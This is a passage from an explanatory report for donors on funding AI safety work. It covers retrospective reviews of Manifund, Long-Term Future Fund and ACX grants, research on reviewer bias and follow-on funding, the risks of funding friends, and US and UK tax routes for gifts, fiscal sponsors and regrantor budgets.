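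The calculation also leaves out what would have happened without the regrantors. In *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, Richardson (2025), who had recently joined Manifund, judged that the regrants let Timaeus start several months sooner but that it would probably have got its later money anyway. Hoogland agrees about the earlier start, but is also "pretty sure" that the regrantors' public backing played a significant role in Timaeus winning later grants.

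The return depends heavily on the chance that Timaeus would never have formed without the regrants. As a rough calculation, suppose that chance was 10%. Using Manifund's 20% share, the regrants then caused an expected $3.2 million of later funding. Coefficient would otherwise have spent that money on something else, so the gain is only the extra good Timaeus does with it. If Timaeus's part of Resolution does 1.2 times as much good per dollar as Coefficient's funding bar requires, the gain is worth 0.2 × $3.2 million = $640,000, or about 4.5 times the $143,000 regranted. If the chance was only 2%, the gain is $128,000, slightly less than the amount regranted.

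These invented figures leave out the value of the first project and of the months saved. Manifund puts great weight on speed, citing a forecast that the leading AI company will be only three months ahead of its rivals when it fully automates its own research. That would make safety work finished three months earlier unusually valuable. The regrants to Timaeus were probably very good, but the evidence doesn't show that they were valuable enough to justify the cost of the whole programme.

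### Judging all the grants

Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants, worth $5.1 million in total, that 22 regrantors made to 201 projects. To choose which successes to feature, Manifund asked Claude to rank the grants in hindsight, then wrote up six of the top eight entries, one of which covered both Neuronpedia and Bloom.

Manifund argues that a few successes can prove the value of such a programme, and this is partly right. Early-stage funders expect most grants to achieve little and a few to achieve a great deal. A programme can be worthwhile even if 195 of 201 projects achieve nothing, as long as the other six are worth more than the whole programme cost. A funder that made only safe grants might have a higher success rate but do less good.

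But Manifund would also need to show that its money caused the successes and that the other projects did no harm. Some people who attract early money would have succeeded without it. If 3% of the 201 projects would have succeeded anyway, Manifund would have about six successes to report even if its grants had made no difference.

The highlighted grants are also all from July 2023 to August 2024. In the cycle that began in spring 2025, regrantors gave about $2 million in 146 grants, and nearly a third of the money went to Forethought, Lightcone Infrastructure and Apart Research, which already had staff and published work. The success of Timaeus is weak evidence about how well grants like these work. At least 17 of the 146 grants were for less than $1,000, often for a conference trip or a share of a project's costs, and a review would have to judge those by different standards.

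Someone reviewing the whole programme could avoid some of these problems by judging each grant against a goal the regrantor wrote down when making it. The goal for Timaeus was to find out whether its research approach was worth pursuing. Richardson concluded that it was, citing several papers and evidence for the abrupt changes during training that the approach had predicted. That result is less striking than a 53-fold return, but it answers the regrantors' question.

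Richardson also recorded some disappointments. The 2024 edition of Leech's Shallow Review, which attracted funding from Coefficient, received about half as many votes on the forum LessWrong as the previous edition. Leech never produced the polished report for policy readers, and the spare money went towards the next edition. Nanda, who had made the first grant, thought less of the result than Richardson did, though Richardson would still have endorsed the grant.

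Funders can record their expectations with little effort. When Bergal and colleagues published the Long-Term Future Fund's grants for late 2021, Bergal named three that had looked most exciting in advance, including $50,000 for Wentworth's alignment research and $18,000 for a writer on technological progress. A later reviewer could compare those three with the rest of the round. A reader of the fund's reports suggested spending 2% of its grant money on outside evaluation. The same share of all Manifund's regrants would be about $100,000, or $500 a project.

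### Long-Term Future Fund grants, 2018 to 2019

Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, tried to assess nearly every grant from the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds by searching Google and two online forums for the grants' results. Recipients had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere left out five grants, totaling $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

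| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants met or exceeded expectations, and six did not. The other six, which received 36% of the money, are hard to judge. The success rate is therefore between 48% and 74%, depending on how those six turned out. Sempere at first assumed that people with no visible output had failed, but when he followed up on some of them, he found work that was unpublished or hard to find. A donor who relied on a web search would therefore undercount successes.

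Sempere published only two of the individual assessments, to avoid embarrassing people who had taken reasonable risks. One covers a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. His videos averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made after it averaged 107,000. At roughly 7 cents a view, the grant looked cheap, and Sempere rated it more successful than expected. But Miles also earned about $12,000 a year from supporters, and nobody knows how many viewers went on to work in the field.

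The other grant was $50,000 for a community centre in Moscow. Its organiser said the money kept the centre open until 2020, when it became self-sustaining. Sempere rated the grant as successful as expected but noted that the case for its impact was much the same as three years earlier, so a project can earn this rating by surviving.

People who had already done the kind of work they applied for did significantly better. This suggests that someone's unpaid work is a good guide to what they will do with a grant, though a funder that requires it will miss people who can't afford to work for nothing. Sempere had no access to applications or private references, and judged results against expectations inferred from the fund's short public explanations.

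Later grants from the same family of funds have had only patchy scrutiny. *Review of Past Grants*, written by an outsider, examined a $100,000 grant that EA Funds approved in July 2022 for a video game about the difficulty of building an AI that lets people switch it off. The grant's main evaluator replied that they probably wouldn't make the grant today and that the creator seemed not to have done very much with it. The evaluator added that it dated from the peak of a period when money was abundant and good projects were hard to find. One manager said the organisation had commissioned some retrospective reviews but was unhappy with the results.

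### The ACX Grants after one to three years

Scott Alexander's ACX Grants are a larger group, though most have nothing to do with AI. *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, which he published on Astral Codex Ten in June 2025, reports what he had learned about the 40 projects in his first round, announced in late 2021, and the 33 in his second, from early 2024. It gives no overall score. Seventeen of the 73 recipients sent no update, although Alexander could find public information about many of them, and four more asked him to keep most details private. Two returned the money, and in at least nine other cases the original plan failed or was dropped.

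Some of the people whose plans failed went on to useful work elsewhere. One lost an election and now works at an AI policy think tank. A team building software to check drug trial designs showed it to American and European regulators, then switched to AI safety when GPT-4 came out. Whether a review counts these two cases as failures or successes may depend on whether it looks at the original plans or the later careers.

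The grants aimed at AI safety seem to have done fairly well. A graduate student who needed money to travel to job interviews got a professorship and now leads AI safety research at a university. Luca De Leo, who wanted help getting started in the field, runs an AI safety group at the University of Buenos Aires. An exploratory grant to an Australian lobbyist led, after a change of name and leadership, to Good Ancestors, the only nonprofit to give oral evidence to an Australian Senate inquiry on AI. Another grant paid for a research workshop, which took place as planned. Apart Research had an active training programme but urgently needed money.

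Alexander also tried to value the whole portfolio. He estimated the startups among his recipients were worth about $50 million. If early investors usually get 5%, the grants would have bought $2.5 million of shares. Only about a fifth of the projects were trying to become valuable companies, so if the charitable projects had done equally well, they would add another $10 million. The two rounds cost about $3 million. He called this a sanity check and noted that one company accounted for much of the value. Like Manifund's calculation, this one credits early money with a share of everything that followed.

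He concluded that it was not obvious he should continue, though he was inclined to. He ran a third round in 2025 and hasn't yet reported how its projects turned out.

Two of his lessons complicate the case for backing unknown people. Recipients with recognised credentials who worked in conventional ways usually did better than small, scrappy startups, which disappointed him. He had also often suspected that a project would reach an interesting milestone and then stall, and he was almost always right. He thought he should have taken those doubts more seriously. However, the prediction-market company Manifold, one of his biggest successes, was a small startup when he gave it $20,000.

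Recipients' one-year reports were a poor guide to how their projects would turn out. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Project Updates* (2022) includes recipients' ratings of their own progress, which averaged 6.5 out of 10, where 5 meant about as well as expected. A group developing open-source vaccines gave itself a 6, but three years on Scott Alexander, who runs the grants, judged that the project had mostly fizzled out and that he should have seen this coming. A team that rated itself 5, because its plan for tutoring software probably wouldn't work, later used parts of the work to found a startup.

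Nobody has yet published a comparable review of a whole round of AI safety grants from the past few years. Giving What We Can, a charity that recommends funds to donors, wanted to complete several evaluations of funders working on catastrophic risks in 2026 but fell short, according to its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. It also can't apply its earlier assessment of the Long-Term Future Fund to the Transformative AI Fund, which has a new team and a different scope. EA Funds has promised quarterly reports on the new fund, including an assessment of its impact. It expects most of the grants to achieve little or nothing and a few to achieve enough to justify the rest.

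### Evidence from a small grant to energy companies

None of these reviews has a comparison group, so they can't show what a grant caused. Economists have estimated this in other fields, usually by comparing applicants who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost. Sabrina Howell did so for American energy startups in *Financing Innovation* (2017). The US Department of Energy gives small companies research grants in two phases, about $150,000 for early proof-of-concept work and then, for some winners, about $1 million for further development.

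Officials ranked the companies in each competition without knowing how many the budget would cover, so companies just above the funding cutoff should have been similar to those just below it, apart from the grant. Howell found that a first-phase grant increased a company's chance of later raising venture capital from about 10% to 19%. It also led to more patents and made the company more likely to earn revenue. The $1 million second-phase grant had little further effect, perhaps partly because some of the most successful first-phase companies had already found private investors and didn't apply.

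A small grant could attract investors by paying for work that shows whether the technology is any good, or investors could take the government's choice of the company as a sign of quality. Howell concluded that the money mattered mainly because it paid for prototypes. The effect was stronger for companies short of cash, which fits this explanation.

This is a reason for donors to fund work that produces evidence, such as a pilot experiment, a dataset or a first draft of a paper. A $5,000 grant could cover an experiment's compute, and the applicant could show the results to a larger funder. That is roughly what happened with Timaeus, whose first grant paid for six months of work on whether its approach was viable.

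But Howell's companies differ from AI safety researchers in important ways. They sell products, so investors had a commercial reason to look for good companies and could judge them by revenue. The smaller of the two grants was also 20 times the size of Long's. Companies that didn't win a grant mostly had to look for private money, whereas an AI safety researcher rejected by one funder can now apply to several others, so any single grant should matter less.

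A grant may also matter more as an endorsement in AI safety. An investor in solar panels can test a prototype instead of relying on an official's opinion of the company, but a grantmaker assessing a new research agenda has less to test and may reasonably rely on Hubinger's opinion. Manifund's regrantors publish their reasons partly so that other funders can use them.

### Winners and near-winners in Dutch science

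Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt studied a setting closer to research funding in *The Matthew effect in science funding* (2018). The title refers to the biblical saying that those who have will receive more. The Dutch national research council awards grants of up to €250,000 to scientists who have recently finished a PhD. Reviewers score the applicants, and the council funds those above a cutoff. The sociologists compared applicants who scored just above the cutoff with those just below it.

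Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much later research funding as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000. The two groups had almost identical scores, so differences in ability are unlikely to explain the gap. The gap arose partly because the losers were less likely to apply for other grants. Rejection seems to have discouraged people who were about as good as the winners.

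This weakens follow-on funding, meaning the later and usually larger grants to people an earlier funder backed first, as a measure of success. Follow-on funding is public and reflects the judgement of other funders, but in the Dutch case an early win brought more money later even when the winner was no more promising than the loser. If the council's budget is fixed, much of the extra €180,000 probably came at the expense of other scientists. Whether this was good for science depends on whether the winners used the money better than those scientists would have.

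AI safety has few grantmakers, and many of them read each other's explanations, so an early grant could easily bring in more money in the same way. A funder that sees Timaeus win a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund may treat it as evidence of quality, even though that fund relied partly on Hubinger's endorsement. Later grants are stronger evidence when the new funder has examined results produced since the first grant. By 2025, when Coefficient gave Timaeus two grants worth $3.5 million, the group had published many papers.

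The ACX Grants show that follow-on funding can be a misleading sign of success in the short term. Within a year of the first round, several recipients had received much larger grants from the FTX Future Fund, the charity of a cryptocurrency exchange. Alexander wrote in 2022 that this might be the most important result of his programme, because it moved more money than he had. FTX went bankrupt soon afterwards. The projects FTX had supported included the drug-trial software, whose team later abandoned that work for AI safety.

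The Dutch result does support helping people whom funders narrowly reject, since some of the harm from rejection seems to come from applicants giving up. A few thousand dollars and some encouragement might keep a good researcher applying. A donor could start with the 58 projects in the grantmaking.ai round that reviewers endorsed but that didn't get funded, although the reviewers didn't score them precisely enough to show which ones only just missed. The donor can ask these applicants whether they have applied anywhere since. Someone who stopped because of the rejection, and not because they had a better idea of what to do next, may gain more from a small grant than someone with other applications pending.

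## What goes wrong when donors fund people they know?

A donor who funds someone several funders have rejected may have noticed something they missed, or may just like the person. The donor can struggle to tell which, because the knowledge and the affection both came from the same years of working together.

### Why it is hard to refuse a friend

A donor who likes an applicant may remember the paper the applicant finished and forget the two they dropped. Loyalty adds to this bias, for instance if the applicant once helped the donor find a job. Friends in the same field also tend to share blind spots. If they learned the subject from the same people, the donor may find the plan convincing for the same reasons the applicant does, and both may miss an objection that would be obvious to an outsider.

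The break-even rule for fixed costs can also describe the awkwardness of saying no. Suppose a donor would give up K dollars' worth of good to avoid turning a friend down. Leaving aside the donor's time, they will then approve a grant of size G whenever

v/b ≥ 1 − K/G,

where v/b is again the project's value relative to the funder's bar. If K is $2,000, a friend's $20,000 project has to be only 0.9 times as good as the bar. A $5,000 project has to be 0.6 times as good, and a $2,500 project 0.2 times. Saying no is about as awkward for a small sum as for a large one, so it distorts small grants most. Those are also the grants where an individual has the lowest costs compared with a foundation.

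### The screening example with a biased donor

In the earlier screening example, a donor approved eight of the ten strong applicants (worth 5 times the bar) and nine of the ninety weak ones (worth 0.2 times), and the grants averaged 2.46 times the bar. Suppose instead that the applicants are the donor's friends. The donor still approves eight of the strong ones, but also approves 36 of the weak ones (40%) because it's too hard to refuse a friend. The 44 grants then average (8 × 5 + 36 × 0.2) / 44 = 1.07 times the bar.

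| Share of weak friends approved | Grants made | Chance that a recipient is strong | Value per dollar (bar = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 | 47% | 2.46 |
| 20% | 26 | 31% | 1.68 |
| 30% | 35 | 23% | 1.30 |
| 40% | 44 | 18% | 1.07 |
| 44% | 48 | 17% | 1.00 |

The 27 extra grants, at $5,000 each, cost $135,000 and do as much good as $27,000 spent at the bar. If each grant also uses $500 worth of the donor's time, the advantage disappears at about 39% instead of 44%.

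An impartial stranger who knows less than this donor can still do better. A stranger who approves only six of the ten strong applicants, along with 18 of the weak ones, achieves 1.4 times the bar.

### Reviewers at the National Institutes of Health

In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), the economist Danielle Li studied whether expert reviewers at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, lose more to bias than they gain from knowledge. Committees of about 30 scientists score the applications, and the NIH funds them largely in order of score. Li linked 93,558 applications from 1992 to 2005 to the reviewers at each meeting. She counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. An earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), describes the design and figures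 in detail.

Li needed a measure of quality that also worked for rejected applications. Applicants for these grants often submit nearly finished research and publish it even if the NIH turns them down. So she counted later citations to articles the applicant published on the same topic within a year of the review, too soon for the grant to have paid for them.

Li also had to account for better scientists getting more citations, including from reviewers. Committee members who serve four-year terms have research records similar to those of temporary members, but more influence. She therefore compared applicants cited by the same total number of reviewers but by different numbers of four-year members.

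Each additional long-serving committee member who was close to an applicant raised the chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points, or 3.1%. Most of this increase was bias, which helped an applicant about as much as improving the quality of their work by a quarter of a standard deviation. But committees were also over 50% more responsive to quality when a long-serving member was close to the applicant. Weak applicants could therefore be hurt by having a reviewer who knew their work well.

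Li then estimated that if committees had ignored these connections, about 2,500 decisions would have changed, and the funded research would have produced 2% to 3% fewer publications and citations. In the published abstract, Li concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) puts the loss from excluding close reviewers at about 3%.

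This result is only partly reassuring for donors. The NIH does not let an applicant's coauthors, colleagues, advisers or former students discuss or vote on the application, so Li measured how close reviewers' work was to the applicant's, not friendship. Each close reviewer also sat on a committee of about 30 people. In Li's model, the committee follows the advice of a slightly biased reviewer because the information is useful and ignores a heavily biased one, but a donor giving alone has no such check.

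### Evidence on personal ties

Studies of more personal connections are less encouraging. Hu and Huang (2022), in *Connections and Scientific Grants*, examined China's main public funder of basic research. They counted a researcher as connected to a panel member if the two had worked on the same grant before, and about 55% of a typical panel member's connections were colleagues. In years when the panel member sat on a committee, the connection more than doubled the number of grants the researcher won. The effect almost disappeared if that committee handled a different field or type of grant, which suggests that the panel member's influence mattered more than the researcher's talent.

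Connected winners published as many papers as other winners, but 9% fewer as first author, and those first-author papers received 15% fewer citations. Hu and Huang attribute the pattern mainly to favouritism. Their records cover only successful applications, so they couldn't compare winners with rejected applicants as Li did. They also stress that exchanging favours is important in Chinese society, so the effect could be smaller elsewhere. Onishi and Owan (2022), in *Information Advantage or Bias Related to Social Ties*, found a similar pattern in Japan, where reviewers gave higher scores to applicants from their own department or university, and to people with whom they had applied for grants, even after accounting for the quality of the proposal.

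Friends who give together face a related problem. In *The cost of friendship*, Gompers, Mukharlyamov and Xuan (2016) studied venture capitalists, who often invest jointly in young companies. Those who shared an ethnic, educational or career background were more likely to invest together, and their investments were less likely to succeed, especially at an early stage. Investors who chose partners for their ability did better. The failures were most likely due to poor decisions after the group had invested. Donors who are friends might make the same mistake by putting off a difficult conversation three months into a project.

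### What a grant can do to the recipient

A grant to a friend can damage the friendship. Kaufman tentatively thinks relationships between grantmakers and recipients are fraught, perhaps especially before anyone has agreed to give money. A friend who knows that a donor has $20,000 to give may start behaving like an applicant, and the donor may wonder why the friend got in touch.

A reader of an article advising small donors to support people they know described a similar problem with loans. The reader's friend lent money to acquaintances with steady jobs and good incomes, and earned a lot because he knew more about them than a bank would. Eventually one of them defaulted and he struggled to collect. He realised that he had neglected the social costs and overestimated his skill at choosing borrowers. The reader would therefore want a professional opinion on a friend's project even if they felt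 confident about it, partly to avoid having to end the funding themselves.

A recipient can also come to depend on one donor. A researcher who lives on $4,000 a month from a friend may hesitate to drop the friend's favourite research question or publish a result the friend dislikes. If the donor loses a job or changes their mind about AI, the researcher loses their income. Institutions can withdraw money too, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund did with its grant to Wentworth, but recipients don't usually have to see an institutional funder socially.

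The recipient may also lose more money than the donor gives. Suppose someone earning $120,000 a year leaves their job for six months on a $30,000 grant. They give up $30,000 in pay, and if they then need four months to find another job, they lose another $40,000. Their total loss is $70,000, more than twice the grant. They may accept the risk because they trust a friend's encouragement, although the friend may be no better than a stranger at predicting whether they will be hired afterwards.

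Many people recover well from a failed project, as several ACX Grants recipients did. But people who regret leaving a job may be less likely to send updates, so the updates donors receive probably understate the problem. Leaving a job is least risky for someone who was going to change careers anyway or whose employer would take them back. It is riskier for someone whose visa depends on their job or who would struggle to return to their profession.

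### Projects that others refused for good reason

Adverse selection, which Stein-Perlman called the winner's curse, means that the opportunities a donor sees are worse than average because better-informed people have already turned them down. Giving to friends makes this more likely, because someone whom several funders have refused may well ask friends next. The donor then hears only the applicant's account of those refusals, and the applicant may not know the real reasons. In 2024, for example, the Long-Term Future Fund told at least some applicants in a standard rejection that it had too many applications to give feedback.

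Most weak projects only waste money, but some do damage. A researcher might publish a method that helps people get around a safety measure. An inexperienced campaigner might annoy lawmakers who would otherwise have listened to the next group. Someone with a history of mistreating colleagues might use a grant to run an event for students.

A few harmful projects can outweigh many good ones. Suppose that five of the ninety weak applicants in the example would do harm, each losing 10 points of good per dollar, and that donors approve harmful projects as often as other weak ones. The careful donor then funds an average of 0.5 harmful projects and still achieves 2.16 times the bar. The donor who approves 40% of weak friends funds two, and that donor's average falls from 1.07 to 0.61 times the bar.

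More funders make the problem worse. Suppose ten funders independently consider a harmful project and each has a 10% chance of wrongly approving it. The chance that at least one approves it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic person decides for everyone. A donor who believes in a project that nine informed people have turned down should consider that they may be wrong.

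Some refusals are weak evidence about a project's merits. A funder may have found the request too small or outside its scope, or may have run out of staff time. Concerns about the applicant's conduct, or about harm from the work, matter much more. A donor can ask the applicant which funders have turned them down, and for permission to speak to those funders. An applicant who won't agree may have a good reason, such as a personal dispute, but the donor should find out the reason before paying.

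### Money that stays inside one social circle

Bias can also reduce the number of good applicants. In Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased* (2013), Li said that researchers who expect the NIH to be biased against their field may put less effort into their research and applications. She told the American Economic Association that a student from a minority or a rural institution might never enter a field that seems "very clubby". Her estimate of the net benefit of close reviewers doesn't include these losses, because people who never apply don't appear in the data.

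One donor who gives $5,000 to a friend has almost no effect on whether outsiders ask for funding. But thousands of Anthropic employees will soon have money to give, and many of them know the same people. If most give to friends, outsiders may reasonably stop asking, and donors who then see few good outsiders may conclude that most of the talent is in their own circle. Donors in places that grantmakers rarely visit can have the opposite effect.

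### Professional grantmakers have friends too

Critics make similar complaints about the large AI safety funders, which they say rely too much on networks in the San Francisco Bay Area and London and struggle to find organisations outside them. In 2025 the director of a Washington AI policy advocacy group that had closed for lack of money examined the careers of AI safety grantmaking staff at Coefficient Giving, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He found nobody who had been a grantmaker at a philanthropy outside the effective altruism movement. He also counted about four people with a background in academic-style research for each one with experience of political advocacy, and thought that friendly relations with researchers might subtly bias the staff's decisions.

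The director recommended scoring applicants on written criteria. He had run grant competitions for homelessness services for five years, where judges awarded points for results such as providing as many apartments as promised. He also said that if he had known what his donors expected in 2023, he would quite possibly have turned down their money. He had a personal stake in the argument, because Coefficient had rejected his group, partly over doubts about its political skills, and several other funders had also declined.

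He sent a draft to the five funders, and some offered corrections that he said didn't affect his main point. One manager at the Long-Term Future Fund replied that no functional fund had "formalized grantmaking criteria", and that the fund deliberately employed people with different principles. Its managers did score each application from −5 to +5, and approved those whose average passed a threshold. Another grantmaker worried that recipients would game explicit targets, for example by holding hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff. Coefficient has published criteria for AI governance grants, but says it judges applications as a whole.

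The director was right that written criteria would help applicants decide whether to apply, but the criteria may not make funding decisions much better. The NIH has had written criteria, numerical scores and strict rules on conflicts of interest for decades. Yet Li found that in the worst quarter to third of its committees, better applications were less likely to get funding. This may be because these committees had other aims, such as supporting new researchers. AI safety research is also harder to score than a housing programme, because nobody can count its results within a year.

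Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in such a small field. When the Long-Term Future Fund closed, it decided to distribute much of its remaining money through Lightcone Commons, which was founded by Habryka, one of the fund's managers. To avoid the appearance of a conflict, Lightcone waived its 5% fee on this money, which would have been $140,000 on the full $2.8 million. A reader welcomed the waiver but thought the bigger issue was that many grant recipients would probably be friends and former colleagues of the people choosing them. The reader considered this inevitable, and acceptable as long as everyone recognised it.

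Funders have done more about access, through open applications such as those of BlueDot and the Transformative AI Fund. These change who applies, but reviewers may still prefer people they know. A large funder has at least one advantage over an individual in handling conflicts of interest, because it can give an application from one staff member's friend to another staff member.

### Safeguards for an individual donor

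Individuals can copy this by asking for a second opinion from someone who doesn't know the applicant. Suppose the donor who approves 36 weak proposals from friends sends all 44 proposals to an adviser, who rejects half of the weak ones and one of the eight strong ones. The remaining 25 grants achieve 1.54 times the bar instead of 1.07. The adviser doesn't have to be neutral, since in the economic model of *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise*, a second expert can help the decision-maker even if that expert is at least as biased as the first. But someone who shares the donor's background may miss the same flaws, so a sceptical researcher from another part of the field is a better choice than a mutual friend.

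The reader who told the story about loans suggested that small donors could advise on or fund one another's friends. Two donors could go further and let each other make the final decision about their friends. Each would write down what they know about their own friend, and the other would be free to say no. This loses some knowledge that is hard to put into words, but it removes the awkwardness of refusing a friend and takes a few hours at most.

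Writing down the reason for a grant and a prediction takes even less effort. Before agreeing to anything, the donor might write that there is a 60% chance of a public result by June and that the main risk is the friend losing interest. They can also ask whether they would fund the same plan from a stranger with the same record. If not, they should be able to name what they know that makes the difference. A specific observation, such as "She rebuilt our experiment twice after finding her own error," is more useful than "she's brilliant," which may only reflect affection.

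A donor can also use predictions to learn whether they are biased, but this is slow. In the screening example, a careful donor would average four or five strong recipients in every ten, while a donor who approves 40% of weak friends would average about two. Someone who makes two grants a year would need five years to see ten results, and the difference could still be luck. The notes are useful sooner if the donor reads them before deciding whether to renew a grant.

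A cap on each grant limits the loss from a mistake and makes it harder for a friend to become dependent on the donor. But it doesn't make the donor more selective, because small requests are harder to refuse. A yearly cap on the total given to friends works better, because their projects then have to compete for the money. A donor with $20,000 to give might set aside $5,000 for people they know.

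Disclosing the relationship mainly helps other people. A grantmaker who learns that a recommendation comes from the applicant's former flatmate can give it less weight, and one who finds out later may stop trusting the donor. Disclosure probably does less to improve the donor's own judgement. In the Indian experiment on business grants, having people report in front of their neighbours didn't make them more accurate once money was at stake. Lightcone's fee waiver has a similar limit, since it removed a financial interest but left the friendships in place.

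A fixed end date lets a donor stop without passing judgement on the friend. Otherwise the donor has to decide each month whether to risk the friendship by stopping, and a weak project can continue because nobody wants to end it. The end date can also be hard on the recipient, who has to find other income by then. To make this easier, the donor can say at the start that they won't renew the grant and include an extra month's living costs for job or grant applications. For a researcher who spends $4,000 a month, a $16,000 grant would cover three months of work and one month of applications.

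## Should a donor give directly, through a regrantor or through a fund?

A donor who has agreed to support a friend for four months can send the money directly or through a charity, and the cost depends on the route. A donor can instead let a regrantor or the staff of a pooled fund choose the recipient.

### Paying a person directly

The simplest route is a bank transfer. American donors can't deduct such a gift from their income, but they rarely owe tax on it. According to the IRS's *Frequently asked questions on gift taxes*, a donor can give any number of people up to $19,000 each in 2026 before the gifts count for gift tax, and a married couple can give each person $38,000. The individual limit rises to $20,000 in 2027, according to Newsroom America's *IRS Releases 2027 Tax Inflation Adjustments, Standard Deduction Rises to $33,200* (2026). A donor could therefore stay within the limits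 by paying a researcher $19,000 in December 2026 and $20,000 in January 2027, which would cover more than nine months at $4,000 a month.

A donor who gives one person more than the annual exclusion, $19,000 in 2026, files a gift tax return but usually owes no tax. The excess counts against a lifetime exclusion of $15 million. Someone who gave a researcher $60,000 in 2026 would use up $41,000 of that lifetime exclusion and owe nothing. Tuition that a donor pays for someone else doesn't count against either exclusion, which helps if the recipient needs a course rather than a salary.

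Shares that have risen in value make a worse personal gift than cash, because the recipient takes over the donor's original purchase price for tax purposes. If an AI company employee bought a share at $10 and gave it to a researcher who sold it at $100, the researcher would owe tax on the $90 gain.

The lost deduction matters much more to large donors than to small ones. Americans can either itemise their deductions or take a standard one, which will be $16,600 for a single person in 2027. Someone who gives $5,000 and has few other deductions will take the standard one, so they lose little by giving to a friend instead of a charity. A single donor with an income of $260,000 who gives $50,000 to charity saves roughly $10,000 in federal income tax, but would save nothing by giving the money to friends.

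British donors also get no income tax relief on a gift to a person. Gift Aid, which adds 25p to each pound that a taxpayer gives, covers only charities and amateur sports clubs. *Gift aid*, a guide from the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, warns that donations to individuals through crowdfunding sites may not qualify. Nor do British donors get relief on gifts to foreign charities, under a rule in HMRC's *HS342 Charitable giving* (2026) that took full effect in April 2024. Paying a researcher through an American charity therefore gives a British donor no tax advantage over paying the researcher directly.

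The other British tax is inheritance tax, which can apply if the donor dies within seven years of the gift. A donor can give away £3,000 a year free of this tax, according to the government's guide *How Inheritance Tax works*, and can carry an unused allowance forward for one year. Suppose a donor with only that year's £3,000 left gives a friend £20,000 and dies two years later. Their estate, if large enough to be taxed, could owe 40% of £17,000, or £6,800. The friend would face a bill only if the donor had given away more than £325,000 in the seven years before death.

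Regular payments are simpler still. The guide sets no limit on what a donor can give from their monthly income towards someone's living costs, provided the donor can still meet their own. A salaried donor who sends a researcher £500 a month fits that description well, though they should keep a record for whoever handles their estate.

### Why a donor-advised fund can't pay a friend

Some of the money that AI company staff plan to give will pass through donor-advised funds, and almost none of that can go straight to a person. The charity that runs the account, called the sponsoring organisation, legally owns the money, and the donor only recommends grants. According to EY (2023), a sponsoring organisation that pays any "natural person" from the account owes a 20% tax on the payment, which would be $3,200 on a $16,000 grant. An IRS notice on the website of CSUSB, a Californian university, describes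 a separate tax on any manager who knowingly approves such a payment. Sponsoring organisations therefore refuse these requests.

The law exempts some accounts, and in 2023 the US Treasury proposed rules specifying which ones, including certain scholarship and disaster relief funds. The Council on Foundations' *Taxes on Taxable Distributions from Donor Advised Funds under Section 4966* (2026) still described the rules as a proposal in May. Neither of these exceptions would help someone who wants to pay one particular researcher's rent.

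Young groups that have registered as businesses are also hard to fund, because most donor-advised funds support only established charities, as Manifund notes.

### Using a fiscal sponsor

A fiscal sponsor solves both problems. The researcher or group first asks a registered charity to sponsor them, and the charity checks that their work counts as charitable. The donor, or the donor's fund, then gives to the charity, which signs an agreement with the researcher, sends the money and answers to the tax authorities for how the researcher spends it. The donor keeps the deduction but gives up legal control, so the sponsor has to be free to refuse to pass the money on.

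Sponsors charge fees. Manifund asks large donors for 5% on top of their grants. Lightcone Commons also adds 5%, of which 3% goes to the platform and 2% to the people who evaluate projects, but it charges less to funders who move large amounts.

The charge pays for work that donors tend to underestimate. Before his first ACX Grants in 2021, Scott Alexander assumed that paying people was as easy as typing a number into PayPal. Afterwards he wrote, "Sending money is terrible," and he had Manifund handle the payments in later rounds. Alexander was paying about 40 recipients, so his experience is a poor guide to a single transfer between friends in the same country, but a better one for a donor who plans to support ten people in six countries.

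A sponsor can also handle investments, loans and purchase agreements that few donors could arrange alone. The head of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund used Manifund to invest $400,000 in the company Equistamp and to lend another $400,000 to the research lab Ink & Switch. Manifund usually returns any repayment or profit to the donor's account for further grants, so the same money can support several projects in turn. Another donor used Manifund to agree to buy three essays for $10,000, which makes payment depend on finished work.

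The main drawback of giving through Manifund is the lack of privacy. Manifund publishes the amount of each grant and the reasons for it, so a researcher who has run out of savings may prefer a private bank transfer.

### How a regrantor's budget works

A donor who wants to support individuals but doesn't know any can give someone else a budget. Under Manifund's programme, this works as follows:

1. The donor gives to the whole programme, to a particular regrantor or to someone the donor nominates, and adds 5% for Manifund's running costs.
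2. Manifund chooses the regrantors and sets each one's budget. It looks for good judgement about people, enough spare time, and knowledge of a place or subject that other funders cover badly. It mostly avoids people who already make grants professionally, because they could get the money elsewhere.
3. The regrantor finds a project or picks one from the proposals on Manifund's website. Manifund hopes for at least five hours a month of talking to people and writing up grants.
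4. The regrantor decides alone and publishes an explanation, which other regrantors can read before adding money of their own.
5. Manifund signs the agreement and pays. The money can reach the recipient in under a week.

Regrantors' budgets are large by an individual donor's standards. In 2025, 13 regrantors gave away $2 million. For 2026, Manifund proposed either a similar programme, in which 10 to 15 people would start with $100,000 each, or a $5 million one, in which 15 people with good records would start with $200,000 each and 20 others with $50,000 each. The larger plan would leave $1 million to top up the budgets of those who did best.

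The 5% looks low partly because it leaves out the regrantors' time. Five hours a month at $100 an hour comes to $6,000 a year, or another 6% of a $100,000 budget. The regrantors did this work unpaid when the programme began in 2023, but a donor who hired an adviser would have to pay for those hours.

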